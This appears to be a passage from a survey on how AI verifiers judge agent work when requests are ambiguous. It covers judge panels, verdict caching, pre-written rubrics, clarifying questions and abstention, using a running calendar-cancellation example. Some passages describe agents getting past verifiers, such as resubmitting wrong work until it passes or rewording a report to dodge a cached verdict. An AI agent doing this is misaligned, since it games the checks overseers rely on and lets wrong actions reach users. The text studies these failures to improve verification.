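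More votes also can't supply missing evidence. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, gave verifiers the full record of an agent's run, then a version that hid some of the steps. All the verifiers ran at temperature 0. When a single summary replaced a group of actions, 31.0% of the verdicts that had been correct became wrong or unusable, compared with 20.3% when older history was condensed. Across all the tests, restoring the hidden steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts, and asking again without them recovered fewer. If a summary leaves out the message about the client postponing, five verifiers that read the same summary and vote are unlikely to discover the postponement.

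### Panels of different judges

A panel of different models should make more varied errors than one model asked repeatedly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much information such a panel provides, using the same calculation that applies to Xin's correlation in groups of training attempts. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

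All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On about half of these items, the judges wrongly chose "contradiction". They may have understood that label more broadly than the people who wrote the answer key. Some of the items may also have had a second defensible answer, as with the exam questions that nearly every model "failed" because the key was wrong.

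*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes a panel of ten judges with a lower average correlation, 0.206, which made them worth 3.51 independent votes. The discount applies even when the panel is unanimous, so ten matching verdicts carry about as much evidence as three or four independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training didn't remove the shared errors. Two judges that differed only in the seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, so using different models helps somewhat.

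Panels have modest effects on consistency. On SAGE's hard set, a panel of three strong judges failed to mirror its verdicts on 24.5% of pairs, against 25.0% for its best member. On the easy set, a panel of weaker judges improved the rate from 13.3% to 11.6%. These rates measure only consistency, so they don't show that the verdicts became more accurate.

Letting judges discuss a case can make them less consistent. In most of Feng and colleagues' comparisons, a debate between copies of one model in different roles did worse than a single judge. For Qwen3-4B, the share of mismatched pairs rose from 0.386 to 0.651 on the hard set. Yang and colleagues found large gains when a weak judge debated a strong one, and Qwen3-4B with GLM-5.1 reached 89.7% accuracy. But GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0% on the same benchmark, so using only the stronger judge would have worked as well. The researchers also didn't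 log when the software failed to read a verdict and substituted a default, and these substitutions may have affected the debate results.

Another option is to give better judges more weight. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, used 33 verifiers to select answers to reasoning and mathematics problems. Using correct labels to weight the verifiers beat a plain average by up to 11.2 percentage points. But with labels for only 1% of the data, the accuracy of such methods fell by 20.1% on average. Their system, Weaver, needs few labels because it estimates each verifier's accuracy mainly from how the verifiers agree and disagree with one another.

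Weaver did better than a plain average in tests, but its method assumes that the verifiers' votes are independent given whether an answer is correct. That assumption would fail if verifiers shared a misreading. If most of them took "my Thursday meeting" to mean the team meeting, their agreement would make them look accurate, and Weaver would give less weight to a verifier that favoured the client call. The tests used problems with known answers, so they don't show how often this would happen with ambiguous requests.

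### Agreement as a sign of truth

Some methods for detecting hallucinations sample several answers to the same question from a model and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Semantic entropy, for example, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. If a share *pᵢ* of the answers falls in group *i*, the entropy is −Σ*pᵢ* log *pᵢ*. It is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread out.

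Semantic entropy can overstate uncertainty when answers differ without conflicting. Suppose half of a model's answers to a question about a date are "1926" and half are "in the 1920s". Semantic entropy puts them in two groups and gives the same score as if half were "1926" and half "1929". Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, correct this by checking which answers imply or contradict each other. Since 1926 is in the 1920s, the first two answers support a single date, and the uncertainty falls to zero. It stays high for 1926 and 1929, because they can't both be right.

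This method separated right answers from wrong ones better than semantic entropy did, by up to 7.1% on a standard measure. Dong and colleagues exclude uncertainty that comes from ambiguous questions, and their correction wouldn't resolve it. If half of a verifier's samples say the user meant the team meeting and half say the client call, the readings contradict each other even though both are reasonable. Looking up more facts would help with a disputed date, but this kind of disagreement is a reason to ask the user.

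Agreement between repeated verdicts is weak evidence that they are correct, though disagreement can be a useful warning. Someone who tested the Qwen3-1.7B judge only by repeating identical inputs would have thought it highly reliable. Even at the lowest correlation Yang and colleagues found for Qwen3 judges, two of its votes on the same pair would agree about 97% of the time. Yet it was right on fewer than half of the pairs, and it changed 32% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

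### How a verdict cache works

A cache stores a result so that a program can use it again without repeating the work. For verdicts, the process could look like this:

```
key = fingerprint of (request, work, evidence, rubric, verifier version)
if a verdict is stored under this key and has not expired:
    return the stored verdict
otherwise:
    ask the verifier
    store its verdict with an expiry time
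    return it
```

The key determines which cases count as the same. With exact matching, the program turns the listed items into a short code. Changing even one character normally produces a different code, so the program finds no stored verdict and calls the verifier. With semantic matching, a model converts each case into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the program reuses a verdict if the numbers for two cases are close enough. The expiry time limits how long a verdict remains in use.

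A developer can also store the rubric instead of the verdict. The verifier then judges each new case separately but by the same criteria.

None of the studies described above compared a verifier with and without a verdict cache. The benefits and risks of storing verdicts described below are inferred from how a cache works and from invented numbers, not from measurements.

### Submitting the same work again

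Suppose wrong work has a 30% chance of passing each time the verifier checks it, and correct work has an 80% chance. If the agent may submit unchanged work up to five times and needs only one acceptance, the chance that wrong work passes is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If the program stores the first verdict and reuses it, that chance stays at 30%. The table also includes the results when the verifier gives five independent verdicts at the start and the program stores the majority verdict. The last row assumes that half of the submitted work is correct.

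| | Up to five new verdicts, one acceptance needed | First verdict stored | Majority of five stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong work that passes | 83% | 30% | 16% |
| Correct work that passes | 99.97% | 80% | 94% |
| Precision | 55% | 73% | 85% |

Storing the first verdict improves precision but also makes each false reject final. A fifth of the correct work stays blocked, although nearly all of it would have passed within a few more tries. Storing the majority verdict improves precision further and blocks less correct work because the verifier in this example is right more often than not. If an ambiguous request made the verifier wrong more often than not, storing the majority verdict would save the wrong answer more often than storing the first.

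The 83% figure also depends on each new verdict being independent. If verdicts on the same work are as closely correlated as those of the Qwen3 judges, at 0.95, the model of correlated votes that Yang and colleagues used gives a 32% chance of passing within five submissions, up from 30% with one. With a correlation of 0.68, typical of the MiniMax judges, the chance is about 45%. A cache therefore protects against resubmission mainly when the verifier's verdicts are erratic. It also avoids calling the verifier again, whether or not the verdicts are stable.

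An agent can accidentally bypass exact matching by rewriting just one sentence of its report. The change creates a new cache key, so the agent gets a new verdict even if it cancelled the same meeting. Leaving the report out of the key would prevent this, but then a misleading report and an honest one about the same action would share a verdict.

### When a stored verdict goes wrong

Caching a judge's verdict repeats any chance error in it whenever the same work comes up. Suppose a piece of wrong work comes up 1,000 times, and the judge has a 30% chance of passing it on each independent check. If the judge checks every copy, about 300 pass. If the program reuses the first verdict, there is a 70% chance that none pass and a 30% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is the same, but the errors now occur together. The cache also hides the variation in verdicts that might have prompted someone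 to look at the case. For this reason, Ayyagari recommends making sure that no cache is active when measuring how stable a judge is.

The greater danger with ambiguous requests is a cache key that leaves out something relevant. Suppose the user writes "Cancel my Thursday meeting" in a week with only one Thursday meeting. The agent cancels it, and the verifier correctly accepts the result. A week later, the user sends the same request, but now there are two meetings on Thursday, a team meeting at 10:00 and a client call at 15:00. If the key contains only the request and a general description of the action, such as "deleted one Thursday meeting", the program returns the earlier acceptance, which was based on a different calendar.

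Adding the date, the user and the calendar to the key prevents this mistake. But the case then almost never repeats exactly, so the program rarely finds a stored verdict. A cache is most useful when the text alone determines the right verdict, as with a mathematical proof of a fixed statement, and less useful when the meaning of a request depends on the circumstances, where ambiguity often arises.

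Even a very detailed cache key can't include information that nobody recorded. If the user meant the client call and the verifier accepted the cancellation of the team meeting, the cache stores the wrong verdict. When the user complains, someone has to delete the entry and add the user's correction to the evidence. Otherwise the program will return the same acceptance the next time the case comes up.

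It is safer to discard a cached verdict when something it depended on changes, including the verifier, than after a fixed time. A calendar may change a minute after it is checked, while a verdict on a proof may stay valid for years. In Ayyagari's comparison of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 as judges, the two ranked about 5 of 45 pairs of models in opposite orders on Arena-Hard. The cache key should also include the form of the evidence, because verifiers in Sheshanarayana and Goli's tests often stopped judging a run correctly when they saw a condensed record of it.

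Semantic matching also risks reusing a verdict for a case the verifier has never seen. "Cancel my Thursday meeting" and "Cancel my Tuesday meeting" are close in meaning but call for different actions. A stricter similarity threshold reduces such mistakes, but also the number of verdicts the program can reuse. No threshold can distinguish two identically worded requests that refer to different meetings.

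### Storing a rubric instead of a verdict

A stored rubric avoids some of these problems because the verifier still looks at each case. For calendar requests, the rubric could include the calendar filter's rule of asking the user when several events match. The verifier would then accept the cancellation in the first week but reject it in the second if the agent hadn't asked.

The closest measured evidence comes from SAGE. Feng and colleagues suspected that judges were changing their criteria from one pair of answers to the next, so they had the judge write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair of answers to that question. This reduced the share of pairs with mismatched verdicts by 16.1%, and reduced contradictions within a set of verdicts, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, by 11.0%. They reused each rubric only for answers to the same question, so the experiment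 doesn't show how well a rubric would work for similar requests from other users.

It also measured consistency rather than accuracy. A misreading in a stored rubric affects every case, as it would in a rule written in code, so a faulty rubric can do more damage than a single faulty verdict. But a person can read a short rubric before anyone uses it, notice that it doesn't cover a day with two meetings, and correct it in one place.

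## Settling what the task means before judging it

A filter, a panel of judges or a stored rubric can keep judgments consistent with one reading of the task, even if nobody knows whether the user meant that reading. Other methods deal with the ambiguity itself. The agent can ask the user what they meant, a model can write the criteria before it sees any work, raters can record every acceptable reading, and the verifier can answer "unclear" and escalate the case.

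### Asking the user

The Thursday request needs only one question: "Do you mean the team meeting at 10:00 or the client call at 15:00?" The answer makes the task clear for both models, provided that the verifier's input includes it. If the verifier receives only the original four words, the task is still ambiguous, and the verifier may reject the right cancellation.

Huang and colleagues estimated how well their agents would have done if they had received the information they asked for. When the goal was ambiguous or missing, the estimated success rate rose by an average of 15.3 percentage points. The gain was 17.4 points larger for missing goals than for ambiguous ones, which implies gains of about 24 and 7 points. The gain was 8.1 points for unclear context. An agent is unlikely to ask about a restriction it has no reason to suspect, and the gain for unclear restrictions was only about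 3 points, with agents still respecting the restriction in an estimated 30.1% of runs.

Answers also reduced estimated token use by 7,700 per run when the context was ambiguous, because the agent no longer had to explore. Token use rose by 17,800 when the goal was missing, perhaps because the agent now had a task to carry out.

An agent that asks more often will miss fewer ambiguous requests but may also ask about clear ones. *CLEAT* (2026) trains agents to ask when a question is worth asking, and tests them on both vague and fully specified instructions. The trained agent asked about 85.6% of the vague instructions, so it missed about one in seven. It made the right choice between asking and answering on 83.95% of all instructions. Since this is lower than its score on the vague ones, it must have asked needlessly about more than 16% of the fully specified ones.

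Those needless questions add up, because most everyday requests are probably clear. In the earlier example of 800 clear and 200 ambiguous tasks, an agent with these rates would ask about 171 of the ambiguous tasks, miss 29, and interrupt the user unnecessarily at least 128 times.

The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent asks. In the tests by Pu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 asked the most, but Gemini 3 Pro gained the most per question on office tasks, where it asked in only 18% of runs. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* mentions a benchmark, HiL-Bench, that penalises both needless questions and failures to escalate. *Asking What Matters* adds that the user has to be able to answer the question. For example, a user knows which meeting they meant, but probably not its identifier in the calendar software.

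### Writing the criteria before seeing the work

A verifier that sees the agent's work before interpreting the task may adopt the agent's interpretation. Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which judges agents that carry out tasks in a web browser, avoids this by writing its rubric from the task alone. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* reports that early versions wrote the rubric and scored the run in a single model call. The model tended to write criteria that were lenient or that matched what the agent had done, so the developers separated the two steps.

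If the model had been shown the run in which the agent cancelled the team meeting, it might have written "the 10:00 slot is empty". Without the run, it has no particular reason to mention 10:00. But it also isn't shown the calendar, so it can't take into account that there are two meetings.

*VeriCUA* has its verifier inspect the machine or the recording before writing the rubric. Every mandatory requirement must still come from the user's instruction, and the verifier uses what it finds only to interpret that instruction and locate evidence. For example, if an app stores notes in a particular folder, the verifier can look there for a saved note but can't make that location a condition for success.

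For the Thursday request, inspecting the calendar helps only if the inspection covers its state before the run. Afterwards, one meeting is gone, so the request seems to have had only one possible target. In its Android tests, *VeriCUA* saves a copy of the app's storage before the agent starts, which would preserve both meetings.

#### Requirements the user never stated

Models often add requirements when they write rubrics. In one Universal Verifier example, an agent had to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite, then find songs by its artists on Spotify. An older rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to Spotify, which the user had not requested. The agent earned 5 of 9 points and failed. Under a rubric without the three extra items, it earned 5 of 6, above the pass mark of 80%.

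The developers now tell the rubric writer not to include criteria about information the user didn't ask for. Each criterion must also stand alone, so that an agent doesn't lose points repeatedly for one mistake. For example, one agent had to find the net worth of the boy-band member with the longest surname, and chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. It lost points for the wrong choice but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth.

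Some requirements apply only in certain circumstances. A user asked what a window seat would cost on direct AirAsia flights between Singapore and Langkawi, and asked to be told if none were available. The rubric included four points for reporting the cost, which counted only if direct flights existed. They did, and the agent earned 10 of 13 points overall. If there had been no direct flights, the verifier would have removed those four points from the total, and the agent would have scored nine out of nine.

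A conditional criterion such as "If more than one event fits, the agent asked before deleting" would suit the Thursday request. The rubric writer wouldn't need to see the calendar, because the verifier could check the condition later. But the user never told the agent to ask, so a strict ban on unstated requirements might remove the one criterion that catches the mistake. Whoever writes the rubric instructions has to decide which unstated expectations any user would have.

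#### When the rubric misreads the task

The rubric writer can also misread the task. In one case, the task asked how many people work remotely, but the rubric checked for the number of remote job postings, so the verifier accepted wrong answers. A model that writes the rubric in advance can't copy the agent's misreading, but it may make the same mistake independently. As with a stored rubric, a person can check the criteria before they are used.

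Generating a new rubric for each run may also change how the task is interpreted. When the developers ran identical instructions repeatedly, the verifier's agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.64 to 0.71. They attribute the spread to random variation in the rubrics.

### Separate scores for process and outcome

The Universal Verifier gives each run two scores. The process score is the number of points the agent earned divided by the number available, counting only criteria that apply. The outcome score is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but reports that a login page stopped it can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. In one benchmark, a GPT-5 agent passed 63.5% of the tasks on process and 39.9% on outcome.

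When a task is underspecified, the scoring rules count an agent as successful if it asks the user for the missing information and nothing else is wrong. If the agent makes an assumption instead, it fails on outcome when the result doesn't match the user's intent. This is the right rule for the Thursday request, but the verifier can apply it only if it has the information that the user meant the client call. A separate diagnostic report can label a task as having several valid interpretations or targets, but the outcome is still either yes or no.

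The verdict also depends on which screenshots the verifier examines. A long run may produce dozens, and some verifiers look only at the last few. The Universal Verifier rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, then examines the most relevant ones for each. In the Thursday run, an early screenshot would show both meetings and would be relevant to whether the agent should have asked. The final screenshot would show only the client call, with no sign that there had been a choice.

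The verifier also scores the rubric with and without the screenshots, to expose claims that the agent had no basis for. Checking this thoroughly takes many model calls. The verifier made 65 for one run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, although many of them could run at the same time.

### How well the Universal Verifier agrees with people

The developers tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, a benchmark they built from two sets of agent runs. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, and raters hired through the company Browserbase labelled 106. The table compares the verifier's outcome verdicts with those of two older verifiers, WebVoyager and WebJudge. "FA" is the false accept rate and "FR" the false reject rate.

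| Verifier and model | Kappa, 140 runs | FA | FR | Kappa, 106 runs | FA | FR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

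Upgrading WebVoyager to the Universal Verifier's model cut its false accept rate on the first set from 45% to 10% but raised its false reject rate from 24% to 44%, so the newer model mainly made it stricter. With the same model, the Universal Verifier made fewer errors of both kinds on that set. On the second set, it made far fewer false accepts than the two upgraded verifiers but more false rejects. Its kappa was higher on both sets, so its design seems to account for much of its advantage. It still rejected almost a third of the correct runs in each set.

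The developers report that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. On the second set, its kappa with the human labels was 0.58, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 between two human raters. However, the raters gave the labels used for the 0.58 figure after seeing the verifier's verdicts and reasoning. On the labels they gave beforehand, the verifier's kappa was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between the raters. The false accept rate was 5%, but the false reject rate was 62%.

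The raters changed 34 outcome judgments after seeing the verifier's output, and 33 of the changes brought them into agreement with it. Some of the changes corrected real mistakes. One rater had passed a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions, then changed the judgment after the verifier pointed out a cheaper car in the results. Anyone can confirm a mistake like that by checking the listing, but if the dispute is about what the user meant, a persuasive explanation may simply lead the rater to adopt the verifier's reading.

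The low false accept rate also makes the accepted work look more reliable than it was. Most of the 106 runs failed, and the published error rates imply that the verifier accepted about 15, of which roughly 11 were correct by either set of labels, a precision of about 75%. Precision was close to 100% on the first set of 140 runs, but the developers had used those runs to refine the verifier, so its results there may be optimistic.

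Neither set is a good test of whether the verifier interprets tasks correctly. When a request is unclear, the developers chose to judge success by the user's "primary intent". If someone asks for a restaurant booking through Resy and the agent uses OpenTable, the developers assume that the user mainly wants a table and won't mind, though a user with credit on Resy might. The in-house experts labelled runs by the developers' guidelines. The Browserbase raters practised on ten runs with approved labels and received the verifier's unscored rubric for each task. High agreement therefore shows that the verifier applies this standard much as trained people do, but not that users share it.

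The developers attribute roughly half of the improvement in agreement during development to rubric design, though they call this anecdotal. Changing the model that wrote the rubrics made less difference than changing the model that applied them. GPT-4o accepted 36% of the failed runs in the first set with its own rubrics and 34% with GPT-5.2's, while GPT-5.2 accepted none with its own. All the models followed the same detailed instructions for writing rubrics, which may have made their rubrics more alike.

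### Setting checks for each part of a task

A long task gives a model more chances to misread something, especially when several agents share the work. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to summarise a document's key claim but summarises every paragraph instead. In their system, VeriMAP, a planner model splits the task into subtasks and writes checks for each before any work begins. Some checks are short programs, and others are criteria in ordinary language for a verifier model. Each subtask must pass all its checks. After three failed attempts, the planner writes a new plan.

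Xu and colleagues compared this with a system that had the same kind of planner but a generic verifier, which checked each subtask only against its instruction. The table shows accuracy on two of their five benchmarks.

| Planner | Questions across several documents: generic verifier, planned checks | Olympiad mathematics: generic verifier, planned checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.6%, 78.2% | 29.0%, 41.2% |
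| o3 | 65.8%, 55.8% | 56.9%, 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.0%, 64.6% | 38.1%, 47.7% |

Planned checks helped with mathematics under all three planners but lowered accuracy on the document questions under two of them. Xu and colleagues suggest that writing a good plan can be harder than solving a problem the model already handles well. The gain in mathematics also depends on what the system is compared with, since a single GPT-4.1 agent with the same tools scored 40.8%, almost as much as the full VeriMAP system with GPT-4.1 as planner.

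Planned checks catch misunderstandings between the planner and the agents that carry out its plan, but not the planner's own misreading of the user. The agents doing the subtasks never see the original request. If the planner turns "Cancel my Thursday meeting" into "Delete the 10:00 team meeting" and writes a check that this event is gone, the agent cannot notice the mistake. The check passes, so nothing prompts a new plan. The plan is still useful to a person who reads it before the deletion, because it shows how the planner interpreted the request.

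### Written rules of interpretation

Courts also apply ambiguous wording, and have developed rules for choosing among its possible readings. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested whether such rules make model judges more consistent. They adapted 56 principles that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models and had five open models judge whether responses in real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

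The researchers then took the five principles that caused the most disagreement and gave the judges one of twelve instructions for interpreting them, such as to read a principle narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 bits when they split four to one, and 0.97 bits when they split three to two. Across 5,000 conversations, disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges had no instruction.

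The effect varied between principles. Many of the instructions helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with a rule about "humanity's benefit". The overall benefit may also be overstated, because He and colleagues picked the five principles for how much judges without instructions disagreed about them, and extreme results tend to be less extreme under any other condition.

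They also tried rewriting the principles. One model judged cases under all twelve instructions, and a second step revised the wording to reduce the disagreement. This too made the verdicts more consistent.

It is easy to make verifiers agree if they don't have to be correct. The rule "if several events fit, take the earliest" would make them all wrongly accept the cancellation of the team meeting. The rule "if several events fit, accept only if the agent asked" would also make them agree, without requiring anyone to guess what the user meant.

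Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that ambiguity collapse can also happen in courts. The American judge Kevin Newsom asked language models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". Supporters of this practice think it could make legal interpretation more consistent and limit judges' discretion, but a model's answer can leave out the readings in dispute. A written rule can also leave out readings, but people can see who chose the rule and argue for a different one.

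A longer list of rules can bring its own inconsistencies. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) finds that judges give different verdicts when they apply a full set of rules than when they apply each rule separately. Better prompts, training and rule amendments reduce the problem, but none eliminates it.

### Recording more than one acceptable reading

If there is no fair rule for choosing one reading of a task, evaluators can record several. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use response sets to do this for raters' labels in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*.

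For an agent's task, the record could list the readings themselves and the result each one calls for. A verifier would then judge the work once per reading:

| What the agent did | If the user meant the team meeting | If the user meant the client call | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the team meeting | Pass | Fail | Unclear |
| Cancelled the client call | Fail | Pass | Unclear |
| Cancelled a Wednesday meeting | Fail | Fail | Reject |
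| Asked which one and waited | Pass | Pass | Accept |

This procedure is inferred from the idea of recording several acceptable answers, and none of the studies in this section tested it on agents. It multiplies the number of judgments by the number of readings, and it works only if the list of readings is complete. Guerdan and colleagues allow for raters who overlook an answer they would have accepted on reflection. A model that lists readings can also miss one, and if it lists only the team meeting, the wrong cancellation passes.

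### Letting the verifier answer "unclear"

The verifier in *VeriCUA* marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. In its live tests, a requirement counts as met only if the verifier finds direct evidence in stored data, such as a file or database, and as unmet only if two separate checks contradict it. The verifier can use the agent's own report to decide where to look, but not to establish that a requirement has been met. If a mandatory requirement remains unknown and none is unmet, the verifier abstains instead of accepting or rejecting.

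In three test environments, *VeriCUA* gave a verdict on 70% to 82% of runs, and between 88.7% and 95.1% of those verdicts matched the benchmarks' own checks. A simpler model judge that always gave a verdict matched them on 71.6% to 78.4% of runs. Part of this difference is due to abstaining, which removes hard cases from the count. With every abstention counted as a rejection, *VeriCUA* still matched on 79.5% to 90.5% of runs, and it accepted at most half as many failed runs as the simpler judge.

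The rubric's description of success determines whether the verifier can return "unclear" on the Thursday run. If the requirement is "a Thursday meeting is gone", the verifier can confirm it from the calendar and accepts. If it is "the meeting the user meant is gone", the verifier can't tell from the calendar, so the requirement stays unknown. *VeriCUA* abstains when evidence is missing, but this helps with an ambiguous request only if the rubric has kept the ambiguity.

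When a checker abstains, someone or something else also has to decide the case. Sending every doubtful case to a person or a strong model is expensive, so Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, use cheap verifiers to settle the easier ones. Their system chooses one of two small models to score each answer. It accepts the answer if the score is above an upper threshold, rejects it if the score is below a lower one, and otherwise consults an "oracle", a more expensive source that they treat as correct. It also sends a random sample of accepted and rejected answers to the oracle so that it can adjust the thresholds if they are wrong.

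On a set of mathematics problems, the goal was to keep both error rates below 20%. The system's false accept rate was 16%, compared with 77% and 58% when each small model worked alone under an earlier method. Its false reject rate was 19%, up from about 8%. It used the oracle for about 20% of the answers, and its total cost was 31% of the cost of using the oracle for every answer.

Part of the improvement probably comes from the system giving an answer a higher score when the agent's other attempts at the same problem agree with it. That is sensible for mathematics, but it could mislead the system when a request is ambiguous. If the agent assumes in all five attempts that the user meant the team meeting, the agreement raises the score and makes escalation less likely. Hajihashemi and Shen tested mathematics, logic puzzles and trivia, where each question had a known answer.

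The choice of oracle also matters. In two of the tests it was GPT-4o, and a stronger model could likewise settle a disputed calculation. But it couldn't determine which Thursday meeting the user meant, so that case has to go to the user. The random checks could then be more useful than the thresholds, because a verifier that is confident in the wrong reading never escalates, but a user who occasionally reviews a task the verifier accepted can catch the misreading.

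Escalating is more useful before an action than after it. If the verifier returns "unclear" before the deletion, the user loses a few minutes and both meetings stay in the calendar. If it returns "unclear" afterwards, the user has to restore the team meeting and explain the cancellation to everyone who was due to attend.
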